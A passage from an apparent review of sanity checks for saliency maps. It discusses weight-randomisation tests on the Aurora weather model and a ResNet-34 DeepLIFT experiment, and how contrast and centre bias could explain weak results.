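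*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) reports a less informative test on another weather model, Aurora, which is large and isn't built on a graph. The test fully randomised Aurora, with five seeds for each of three forecasts. The gradient maps from the trained and random networks had an average correlation of 0.009. Ten of the random networks' 15 gradient maps were almost constant, as were all 15 of their integrated-gradients maps. The maps clearly depend on the weights. But if the random weights let hardly any signal through from input to output, which seems likely here, almost any method would return a flat map. The result is therefore weak evidence that the trained maps are good explanations.

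### Random networks compared with pure noise

One experiment found a small benefit from architecture alone. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) made DeepLIFT maps of a ResNet-34 while randomising its weights in a cascade. They computed the maps at the first group of residual blocks rather than at the pixels, enlarged them to image size, and scored them with a deletion test, replacing the highest-ranked parts of the image with grey.

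The scores generally got worse as more layers became random, and the fully random network scored much worse than the trained one. Its maps still scored slightly better than maps of Gaussian noise. Herdt and colleagues take this as a sign that the architecture has some influence on the result.

Noise is a very weak comparison, though. With a black or grey baseline, DeepLIFT scores depend on how active each unit is, and even random filters respond more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. A random network's map may therefore favour patches with strong contrast, which are more likely to belong to an object than to a plain background. That preference would come from the input rather than the filters.

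*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* reports a centre bias in untrained convolutional networks. This bias could also produce the small advantage, because ImageNet photographs often show the object in the middle. Scoring each photograph with the random network's map of a different photograph would separate the two causes, because only the centre bias would carry over.
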